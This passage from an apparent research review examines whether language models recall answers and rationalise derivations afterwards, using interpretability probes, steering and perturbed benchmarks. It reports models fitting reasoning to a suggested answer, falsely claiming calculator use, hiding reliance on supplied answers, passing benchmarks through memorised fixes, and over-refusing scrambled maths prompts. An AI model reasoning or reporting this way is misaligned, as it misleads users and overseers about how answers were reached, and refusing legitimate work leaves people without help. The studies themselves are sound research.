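Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied a similar effect with hints that favour one option. They trained probes on the residual stream and found that activity before the first word of reasoning predicts whether a model will rationalise its way to the hinted option, even when this is hard to tell from the written reasoning alone.

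### Working backward from a suggested answer

Researchers at Anthropic traced one such derivation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku using an attribution graph, a map of how internal features (recognisable patterns of activity) contribute to one another and to the next token. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4.

The model cannot calculate such a cosine directly. The graph showed that it worked backward instead:

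1. Features for the number 4 became active because of the user's suggestion.
2. Features for the number 5 became active because of the problem and a phrase about multiplying by 5 in the model's own response.
3. Together they activated features for dividing by 5, and then for the result, 4/5 = 0.8.
4. These features made the model write 0.8 as the cosine, so that multiplying by 5 gave 4.

With the angle in radians, the cosine is actually about 0.755.

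To check the graph, the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5, and each change moved the model's response away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion, the model produced reasoning that ended in the new number. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, it calculated the root correctly and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. When it had to find the cosine without a suggestion, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and its answer seems to have been a guess.

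This is strong evidence that a model can choose an intermediate value to suit a conclusion. A recalled answer could have the same effect as the user's suggestion, but nobody tested that here. The backward step was also only a single division, and the graph did not show why the model attended to the suggestion.

### Reading the answer before the first step

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for pre-committed answers when the prompt contained no suggestion. They tested five small models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Qwen 2.5, on four kinds of yes/no question:

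- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima
- whether a statement fits a description of how three objects are ordered
- whether an action is socially acceptable
- whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". For 500 training questions, the researchers recorded the residual stream x at the final colon, before the model had written anything. They grouped these vectors by the answer the model eventually gave and took the difference between the two averages:

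w = (average x before a "yes") − (average x before a "no")

They then scored 500 new questions by the cosine similarity between x and w. A high score predicts "yes". The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
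|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social rules | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

The AUC is above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 cases. The lower AUCs for logical deduction make sense if models work out those answers while writing. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on that task from 65.4% to 89.6%.

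Another result complicates this explanation. For each model and task, the researchers took 50 correct responses and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. On logical deduction, the models still gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, although the probe had found only a weak sign of that answer. The probe may have missed answers that were already there, or the models may have worked them out in the few tokens after the colon.

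Across all tasks, removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 cases. Replacing it with subtly wrong reasoning changed 52% to 78% of answers about anachronisms. The substituted text implied the opposite answer without stating it, so the models could not just copy that answer. A model can therefore have an answer available at the start and still change it in response to what it reads afterwards.

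A high AUC could also mean that the probe detects a property of the question instead of a decision about the answer. If a model represents that an iPhone is impossible in 1945, and usually answers such questions correctly, a probe can predict its answer from that impossibility. Cox and colleagues largely accept this. They think the probe detects concepts such as "implausible", which determine the answer in context, rather than a dedicated feature for "my answer is yes".

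To test whether the direction affects the answer, they steered the models by adding a multiple of w to the residual stream at every token after the prompt to push towards "yes", or subtracting it to push towards "no". For comparison, they repeated this with random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. Steering along w changed more answers than the random vectors did in every case. The difference was largest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, whose answers were less affected by the random vectors. The share of answers changed by random vectors generally levelled off at around 50%, as expected if the damage reduced a model to guessing between two options.

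The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so some of the effect may come from directly changing the answer token, without changing an answer fixed earlier.

### Invented premises and conclusions that do not follow

Cox and colleagues then examined the reasoning in responses that steering had turned from right to wrong. In what they call **confabulation**, the model writes a false premise that supports the new answer. One steered model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Another, asked to rank three golfers, changed "Mel finished above Ada" to "Ada finished above Mel" and concluded that Ada had finished first.

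In **non-entailment**, the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow from them. A steered model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected that same statement. The steering cannot have worked by changing the reasoning, because the reasoning still supports the original answer.

The false sum at the end of the divisor transcript is also a case of non-entailment, though an inexact one, because that transcript contained earlier errors too.

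GPT-5-mini classified a sample of 200 steered responses and labelled 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow. It labelled 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment, and judged the other five sound. When it classified the same sample again, 81.5% of the labels stayed the same. Responses with both faults became more common as the steering grew stronger, probably because strong steering damages reasoning in general.

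Confabulation is the more worrying pattern for recalled answers. A reader can spot a sum that doesn't add up, but a false premise early in a long proof may look like an ordinary step.

### Answers that become fixed along the way

A probe may predict a model's final answer even if the model has not yet decided on it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes on the same internal states of Qwen3.5-4B as it solved puzzles with several candidate answers. One predicted the final answer, and the other predicted the candidate the model was about to mention. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, the next-mention probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, while the final-answer probe was correct 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance.

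A probe applied in the middle of the reasoning may therefore detect the next word rather than the eventual conclusion. But in a different set-up, with Qwen3-8B on exam questions, the final answer was easier to read than the next mention. The objection also applies less to Cox and colleagues, whose probe reads the model's state before the reasoning begins. When Han and colleagues applied their probe at the end of the prompt, it did no better than chance, although the model went on to solve 98.7% of the puzzles. Their probe therefore found no pre-committed answer on these multi-step puzzles.

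An answer can still become fixed well before the reasoning ends. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of possible answers after each step in several families of reasoning models. The models typically switched sharply from passing guesses to a stable and confident answer, often within a single step. Later steps had no effect on that answer's probability. Stopping once the answer had stabilized shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. Part of a derivation can therefore be post-hoc even if its earlier steps helped determine the answer.

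Sometimes the answer is fixed by the first step. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 answering a MATH-500 question about which of five runners had the greatest average speed. The runner it eventually named already had a probability of 97% at step 1. The model then calculated all five speeds in ten more steps, without an arithmetic error. A reader would find nothing wrong with this derivation, but the answer's probability never moved by more than 3 percentage points during it.

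Other experiments found no such early commitment. *The Last Word Often Wins* interrupted two Qwen 2.5 models after each step on school-level word problems and found that the answer was not determined early. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) measured how likely a medical model's eventual choice was before and during the reasoning. If the model had chosen first and justified the choice afterwards, this probability should have started high and stayed there, but the paper found the opposite pattern.

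### Recalled or silently computed

An answer fixed before the derivation may come from memory, or the model may have worked it out before writing anything. The runner example could be either. Qwen2.5 models had seen much of MATH-500, but comparing five speeds may be easy enough to do without written steps.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* tries to separate the two explanations. The study covers 11 languages and mainly uses three versions of DeepSeek-R1 built on Qwen2.5. Its researchers cut the reasoning off at regular intervals, made the model answer immediately, and noted whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text. They then calculated a latent reasoning score:

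LRS = average over r of a(r) × (1 − g(r))

Here r is the fraction of the reasoning shown, a(r) is the share of problems the model gets right, and g(r) is the share of those for which the answer had already appeared. If the model solves 60% of problems when shown half of the reasoning, and the answer had already appeared in a quarter of those, that point contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

For English school-level problems, the score was 0.38 for the 7-billion-weight model and 0.53 for the 32-billion-weight one. For AIME problems, the scores were 0.03 and 0.06. Both recalled answers and silently computed ones would raise the score, so the low AIME scores suggest that neither was common for these models on AIME.

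To tell the two apart on the school-level problems, the researchers selected those that a model could solve without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. They changed one number in each problem to change the correct answer, then counted how often the model still gave the old one. They also measured accuracy on paraphrases with the same answer. The table gives the English results in per cent, with ten attempts allowed.

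| Model size | Old answer after a number changed: no reasoning | The same, with reasoning | Correct after paraphrase: no reasoning | The same, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31 | 25 | 70 | 100 |
| 14 billion | 27 | 16 | 86 | 100 |
| 32 billion | 32 | 20 | 81 | 99 |

Without reasoning, the models gave the old answer about 30% of the time. The true rate of recall is probably lower, because about 10% of the edited problems had the same answer as before. The researchers conclude that the models do some memorisation but mostly recompute the solution.

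That is plausible, but the edit test only counts how often a model gives the old answer. A model that no longer gives it may have solved the new problem or just guessed wrong. The paraphrase results are even weaker evidence, because all the numbers stayed the same and a model that had seen a problem in several wordings might recognise another.

A model can also give a right answer after faulty working without having recalled the answer. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors at the start of models' reasoning. In one problem, a woman uses 3 and then 4 of her 16 eggs and sells the rest for $2 each. They inserted "3 + 4 = 6", and the model's reasoning reached a total of $20. In its final response, it added 3 and 4 correctly and gave the right answer, $18, without mentioning the mistake.

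Three versions of DeepSeek-R1 recovered in this way on 55% to 77% of the problems. To test whether the models had memorised the answers, the researchers rewrote the problems with new numbers, names and settings. The models then recovered on 69% to 72% of them. The rate rose for the smallest model and fell by no more than about 6 percentage points for the others, so recall of the original answers can explain little of the effect.

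Such recoveries are rare when nobody plants an error. In unedited responses, a wrong conclusion in the reasoning came before a right final answer at most 1.9% of the time. The experiment shows that models can silently correct an error, but not that this is often why an answer doesn't match its reasoning.

### Answers supplied in the prompt

*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* compared the influence of answers and reasoning by testing five models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 158 Chinese puzzles. Each puzzle was a slightly altered version of a familiar question, and the prompts varied in how much of the solution they included. The figures below are the five models' average accuracy under each condition.

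| What the prompt contained besides the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 89.5% |
| Full reasoning that included the answer | 77.0% |
| The same reasoning with the answer masked | 57.8% |
| Reasoning without the sentences that gave the answer away | 46.5% |
| Nothing | 28.6% |

Masking the answer lowered accuracy by 19 points, even though the rest of the reasoning remained. The paper's headline figure is a 26.90-point drop, but that compares ten models given only the answer with five given masked reasoning.

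Models were also tested with answers and reasoning that conflicted. Average accuracy was 56.58% with a correct answer and misleading reasoning, and 41.39% with correct reasoning and a misleading answer. Both influenced the models, but the answer had more effect.

When the prompt supplied the correct answer on its own, the models explicitly cited it in only about 20% of responses. The rest read as if the model had solved the problem unaided. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* interprets these results as evidence about memory, but the experiment does not test memory directly, because the models could copy the answer from the prompt without retrieving anything from training. As with the cosine problem, the experiment shows how models use an answer once they have it.

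### The missing link to training data

None of these studies both traces a near-duplicate in the training data and shows a model fitting a derivation to the answer it stored from that text. The searches of training corpora found duplicates but did not examine whether models had committed to an answer before reasoning, and the studies of early commitment did not trace where the answers came from. Cox and colleagues leave the connection with memorisation to future work.

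Anthropic's triangle problem, described in the opening section, comes closest to showing a model fit a derivation to a stored answer, because the company could link that answer to rewards during training. But the model's working led to a different answer, so it had not fitted the derivation to the stored one.

Researchers could connect the two by deliberately planting a near-duplicate in the training data. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) fine-tunes models to rationalise after the fact, to check whether detection methods work. A similar experiment could train one model with the near-duplicate and an otherwise identical model without it, then compare their internal states and derivations.

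The yes/no experiments also involve only a few sentences of reasoning, so their results may not extend to long mathematical solutions. A single direction can separate two answers, but an AIME problem has a thousand possible answers, and a difference of averages needs many examples of each answer. Steering is also easier to interpret when there is only one other answer to switch to.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested, behaved differently from the others. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering changed hardly more answers than random vectors did. The researchers suspect that reasoning models rely more on what they write because reinforcement learning has trained them to use it. This is still a guess, since they tested only one such model and one method of steering.

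Recall is in one way easier to detect on harder problems. A model can judge an anachronism almost immediately, so an early answer reveals little about whether the model recalled it or worked it out. A model is much less likely to solve a competition problem before writing any steps, so a confident correct answer at that point would be stronger evidence of recall, especially if the model also failed on new problems of the same kind.

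## What happens when a remembered problem is changed

A stored answer is useful only while the question stays the same, so researchers can look for recall by giving the model a **variant**, an edited version of a well-known problem. The clearest sign of recall is an **original-answer error**, a wrong answer to the variant that would be right for the original problem.

### Four ways to change a problem

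Each change in the table starts from the problem about the divisors of 2025, whose answer is 237.

| Change | Example | Correct answer | What a model relying on recall would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | Fifteen lamps in a grid replace the divisors | 237 | Answer 237 if it recognises the problem |
| New numbers, same method | 675 replaces 2025 | 117 | Answer 237, or put the new numbers into a stored solution |
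| Small edit, different method | "Product" replaces "least common multiple" | 8,199 | Answer 237, or use inclusion–exclusion where it doesn't fit |
| Irrelevant facts | "Maya writes six of the divisors in blue ink" | 237 | Answer 237, unless the 6 gets into the working |

Asking for a product instead of a least common multiple changes little of the text, but the old method no longer works. The solver now has to count the ways to write 2025 as a product of different whole numbers greater than 1. There are 14, such as 25 × 81 and 3 × 5 × 135. Each gives two subsets, one that also contains the number 1 and one that doesn't. So 28 of the 32,768 subsets qualify, the probability is 7/8,192, and the answer is 8,199.

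Changing the numbers or the method can expose recall because it changes the correct answer. Changing the wording or adding irrelevant facts leaves the answer at 237, so a model that recalls it is still marked correct. If accuracy falls after either of these last two changes, the model may have failed to recognise the problem or misread it. A wrong answer to any variant could also just mean that the variant is harder.

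### New numbers and new methods

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared two of these changes on the same 279 problems, taken from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of American school-competition problems. Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two variants of each problem, keeping the edits as small as possible while changing the answer. The original method still solves the simple variant, which usually has new numbers, but not the hard variant, which needs more advanced skills.

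In one problem, ten people sit at a round table, and three chosen at random give a presentation. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a specific order, and the first and third presenters must each sit next to the second. The three must still sit together, but the second presenter must also have the middle seat. This is true in a third of the cases where they sit together, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

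The researchers tested 18 models without tools. The table shows the accuracy of six of them, in per cent, and how many of their errors on the hard variants were original-answer errors.

| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant | Original-answer errors on hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 10 of 61 |
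| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 13 of 171 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 | 10 of 203 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 14 of 263 |

The simple variants hardly affected the strongest models. Most of the others lost a few points, mainly on problems from MATH's training split.

MetaMath-13B, an older open model specialised in mathematics, is an example of heavy recall. It solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 7.3% of their simple variants. On problems from the test part, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the simple variants. Changing the numbers lowered its score only on the training problems, which it had probably trained on in their original form.

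Accuracy on the hard variants fell for every model. Huang and colleagues report drops of 10 to 25 points. Measured from accuracy on the original problems, the drops for 12 of the 18 models are within that range, and the drops for all 18 run from 5 to 32 points.

### How much of the drop is added difficulty

The annotators made the hard variants harder on purpose, so even a model with no memory of the originals would do worse on them. The model o1-mini solved 263 of the originals and 219 of the hard variants, a net loss of 44. Only nine of its errors on the variants matched the original answer. If all nine came from recalling that answer, they would account for about a fifth of the loss. Some of the matches may be coincidences, since competition answers are often small whole numbers.

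A model can also recall a method without giving the old answer. When the researchers read wrong solutions, they found some that ignored a changed condition or applied the original problem's technique without checking that it still worked. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memory. If 40% holds for all 60 of o1-mini's errors, memory would explain 24 of them, more than half of the net loss. But the estimates come from a sample of only 20 errors and depend on judgement.

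One error attributed to memory shows how hard it is to tell whether memory was the cause. The original problem asks for all integers n with ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The only solution is 5. The hard variant asks for the smallest integer n with ⌊n²/9⌋ − ⌊n/3⌋² = 2. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini correctly found that n could be 10 or 13 but gave both as its answer instead of just 10. It answered correctly in the other 15.

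Huang and colleagues think the model was recalling the original problem, which required every solution. It could also have lost track of the word "smallest" during a long calculation, which happens with unfamiliar problems too. The variant is closer to the original than the label "hard" implies, because a solver can extend the published solution from two cases, even and odd n, to three, one for each remainder when n is divided by 3.

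The researchers also gave the models the original problem and its solution before asking for the hard variant. With this help, o1-mini solved 24 variants it had previously failed but failed 24 it had previously solved, so its accuracy did not change. The researchers took the new failures as a sign that the old solution had misled the model. Some would have occurred anyway, because a model that solves a problem 75% of the time will succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, independent attempt about 19% of the time.

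Fourteen of 15 models were more accurate on the hard variants when shown the original solution than when shown a random solution from the same branch of mathematics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.5% with the original solution and 40.9% with a random one. The original solution can mislead a model in particular cases, but on average it helped more than it harmed.

If recall of training problems caused most of the drop, the drop should be larger for problems from the training part of MATH than for those from the test part. For GPT-4o it was, at 31 points against 23. For o1-mini it was slightly smaller, at 15 points against 17. This comparison is weak for recent models because the test problems are also widely available online, and Qwen2.5 could complete many of them from their opening words.

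Memory may explain anywhere from very little to about half of the loss for o1-mini. To narrow this range, researchers would need new problems that are as hard as the variants but don't resemble any published problem.

### Variants that are no harder

Another way to separate memory from difficulty is to make the variant easier than the original. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents RoR-Bench, a Chinese benchmark with 158 pairs of text problems, most at elementary-school level, and 57 pairs with images. Annotators took familiar puzzles from the internet and changed a condition so that the solution needed a completely different idea. They could not just change the numbers, because models already handle that well.

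In one pair of problems, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). In the variant, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. The variant needs no calculation, but OpenAI's o1 got it wrong.

On the text problems, o1's accuracy fell from 86.1% on the originals to 29.9% on the variants, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 86.5% to 22.7%. Across all the models, accuracy fell by an average of 52 points. Yan and colleagues had chosen originals that strong models could already solve, which guaranteed high starting scores, but this selection doesn't explain why the models did so badly on elementary variants.

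A model might assume that the user made a typing error and answer the usual question instead. To test this, the researchers told the models that the problem was correct and should be taken literally. This raised o1's accuracy on the variants to 41.0%, and GPT-4.5's from 26.6% to 37.2%. Across all models, accuracy was still 47 points lower on the variants than on the originals. Some of the errors were therefore reasonable guesses about what the user meant, but most remained even with the instruction.

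The 32 text variants with no solution were especially difficult, and many models, including DeepSeek-R1, recognised fewer than 10% of them as unsolvable. Even if DeepSeek-R1 had missed all 32, they would account for at most 20 of the 64 points it lost.

More reasoning didn't help much either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 25.1% of the variants with extended reasoning and 26.8% without it. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 23.8% with it and 21.4% without. But these models date from early 2025, and later ones have had much more training in reasoning.

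### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and measured how difficult the variants were for people. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives in a town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The reader has to explain how, and the usual answer is that the horse's name is Sunday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, and the explanation is that Monday comes after Sunday.

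Nine models answered every riddle ten times, with extended reasoning switched off. A hundred adults each answered three riddles and three altered versions. The last column shows the share of known riddles that each model could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of the text, as in the earlier tests on MATH-500. All figures are percentages.

| Group | Known riddles solved | Altered riddles solved | Known riddles completed from memory |
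|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 | 25 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | not tested |

People found the altered riddles much easier than the originals, so added difficulty can't explain the models' drop in performance. When the models failed on an altered riddle, they treated it as if it had a trick 90.8% of the time.

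The researchers then tested whether models did worse on altered versions of the riddles they remembered best. They scored how closely each model's completion matched the real text. They estimated that a score one standard deviation higher went with 1.43 times the odds of a correct answer (the probability of a right answer divided by that of a wrong one) for the known riddle, and 0.76 times the odds for its altered version.

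These effects are in the direction expected from recall, but they are modest. Multiplying the odds by 1.43 would raise an 85% chance of solving a known riddle to 89%, and multiplying the odds by 0.76 would lower a 50% chance of solving the altered version to 43%. The average gap between the known and altered riddles was 34 points, so memory of a particular riddle's wording explains only part of it. The models may also have learned that questions phrased like riddles usually contain a trick, a habit that would affect even riddles they couldn't recite.

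Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the same share of riddles from memory, but Gemini solved 86.0% of the altered versions and Claude solved 34.6%. A model can therefore memorize a riddle and still solve an altered version, but Claude is more likely than Gemini to give the familiar answer.

Some of the altered riddles are also strange questions. Someone who asks how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday seems to be hinting at a puzzle, so it is understandable to look for one. At least one intended answer still depends on wordplay. The original riddle gives a sentence full of R's, then asks whether the reader can spell "that" without any R's. The altered version asks the same about T's, and the intended answer is no, because "that" contains a T. The drop remained when the researchers also accepted unusual answers that made logical sense.

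The comparison with people is also limited, because the researchers excluded responses from participants who already knew a riddle, whereas the models knew many of them. The human scores show that the altered riddles are easy for people who don't know the originals, but the researchers didn't measure how often someone who remembers the horse called Sunday would make the same mistake as the models.

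Since extended reasoning was off, the results describe the models' quick answers. A model that first works through the question may notice that the cowboy leaves on Monday. The lack of improvement on RoR-Bench is a reason to doubt this, but results from early 2025 can't settle the question for the models of 2026.

### Irrelevant facts

The best-known evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning comes from GSM-Symbolic, a set of altered GSM8K problems that Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in October 2024. Models' accuracy varied between versions of the same problem and tended to fall when the numbers changed.

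Their most striking result came from adding a sentence that seemed relevant but didn't change the correct answer, such as a remark that some of the fruit in a problem was unusually small. This lowered accuracy by up to 65%. GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Many people took this as proof that language models could not reason.

Other researchers repeated the experiment in March 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the same version of GPT-4o. Apple had not released the problems with added facts, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones, which gave 945 usable problems. At first they found almost the same drop as in 2024.

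They then had GPT-5.5 check whether each added fact was irrelevant, and it accepted only 117 of the 945. In one rejected addition, officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's shots and counted them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the total. In an accepted one, four of the boys in the problem were siblings of some of the girls. On the remaining 117 problems, accuracy fell by no more than 2 points for any model, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

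The disappearance of the drop changes how to read the original result. Better models aren't the reason it disappeared, because GPT-4o was the same model in both experiments and its drop disappeared too. In many of the problems, the models had apparently used an added fact because a reader could reasonably think it mattered, as school problems seldom mention a number for no reason.

The filtering was strict, though, and may have made the test easier for the models. A language model classified facts as relevant or irrelevant, and it may have been most reliable at identifying irrelevant facts that other models also ignore easily. It was sometimes inconsistent, accepting a remark about unpaid leave taken in an earlier month but rejecting one about last month's sale price. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the checking instead, it kept 36% of the problems and agreed only loosely with GPT-5.5, but the drop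 still couldn't be distinguished from zero. With 117 problems, the experiment can't rule out a drop of a few points.

*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* avoids most of this ambiguity by adding irrelevant sentences to the problem. In one example, a man buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and increases its value by 150%. The added sentence says that he runs 60 metres in each sprint. For a stronger test, the researchers added two irrelevant sentences for every sentence in the original problem. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K when the added sentences contained numbers.

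| Model | Original | One sentence added | Twice the original number added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2 | 95.2 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 94.1 | 84.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.5 | 47.5 | 12.0 |

Adding a single sentence without numbers had little effect on most models, so the smaller models were having trouble with the extra numbers, not just with longer problems. They may have been putting whatever numbers were available into a familiar solution. The strong models lost only about 2 points after one added sentence. On AIME 2025, o3 fell from 88.7% to 87.3% with one added sentence and to 80.7% with the most additions.

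None of these drops is good evidence that a model had stored the answers. The added sentence doesn't change the correct answer, so a model that recalled the answer to the original problem could ignore the sentence and still be right. Adding irrelevant facts tests whether a model can choose the right information, which is a separate skill.

### The same problem in scrambled text

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) goes well beyond paraphrase, rewriting problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways that a program can undo exactly. The numbers, logic and answer stay the same. Some versions reverse the order of the words or the letters within each word. Others alternate the words of two problems, or write the text back and forth across a grid. For nearly all versions, the prompt explains how to recover the original text.

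The table shows the average drop in accuracy across these changes.

| Model | Average drop |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude's drop has a different cause from the others. Claude refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols, and Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its restrictions. The drop is therefore weak evidence about its mathematical ability.

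The open models often failed to recover the problem. On AIME 2024, when the text ran across the rows of a grid, reversing direction with each row, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the problems and Qwen3 solved 16%. When the text ran up and down the columns, Gemini solved 65% and Qwen3 about 1%. A vertical layout separates letters that would normally belong to the same token. The researchers counted a response as wrong if it reached the 32,000-token limit, so some models may have run out of tokens after a long attempt at decoding.

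The benchmark can't distinguish robust reasoning from fragile memorisation in a model that decodes the text successfully, although Golikov and colleagues present it as a way to do so. Once GPT-5.4 has recovered a problem from AIME 2024, it has the original wording and could recall the published answer. Conversely, a model that can't read the grid may still be able to solve the problem when it is written normally. The small drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini do show that their scores don't depend on seeing the text in its usual form.

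### Consistency on easy questions

A model may answer one version of a question correctly and fail on another, even when there is no well-known original to recall. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions. The researchers wrote a new question to start each group, so that models would be less likely to recall a published answer, and kept it only if at least one of several strong or fast models got it wrong.

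The study tested 18 models. The best five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and different versions of a question, their average fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. For every group of questions, all five answered correctly at least once in four attempts, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether.

The lower figure could come from random errors rather than from the changes to the questions. A model that made random errors 3% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, even if all four questions were identical. To show that the changes cause errors, researchers would have to compare repeated attempts at one version with attempts at different versions.

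Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with reading images than with text. Most of the remaining errors on these questions therefore seem to come from misreading images rather than from applying a remembered solution to the wrong problem.

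## Recalled fixes in software benchmarks

Benchmarks built from real software projects are especially prone to contamination, because the solutions are as public as the problems. The best known is SWE-bench (2023). Each task comes from a bug report or feature request that the maintainers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved. The model receives the report and the project's repository (its code files) as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue.

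The model then succeeds only if its code passes every hidden test. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass and should keep passing, to show that the change has broken nothing else.

The maintainers' change, known as the reference fix, usually stays in the project's code. A training corpus can therefore contain the exact solution, not just the semantic duplicates found for short programming exercises. Release notes and online discussions may also describe the fix.

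In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 that seemed fair. Developers widely used the resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, to compare coding models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

### Tests that require unstated details

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the audited tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. In 26, they checked for behaviour that the task description did not mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

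One report asks for a diagram tool to take account of Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the report. An otherwise correct solution fails if it gives the function a different name, but a model that has memorized the reference fix can reproduce the name the tests require.

Another task, from the web framework Django, has tests that need a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter may have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2, and Django's release notes list it under 4.1. The model is unlikely to have guessed the version, even if it could have guessed a name as descriptive as `edit_only`. This is unusually direct evidence of recall, because the model wrote down what it remembered instead of making up a derivation for the name.

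GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Later scores imply many more such passes. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had solved 96.0% of SWE-bench Verified, which leaves about 20 failures. Even if all of these were among the 82 faulty tasks, the model passed the other 62. Recall could explain these passes, but a strong model may also infer names from the conventions in nearby code. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too quick to call some tasks unfair.

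### Reciting the reference fix

OpenAI also tested whether models had memorized the tasks. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, adapting its approach to their responses. GPT-5 could see the reference fix, so in the strongest cases a judge model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. Each of the three models reproduced the reference fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks, but OpenAI did not say how many.

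Some published examples are stronger evidence of recall than others. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change, neither of which it could have worked out from the identifier.

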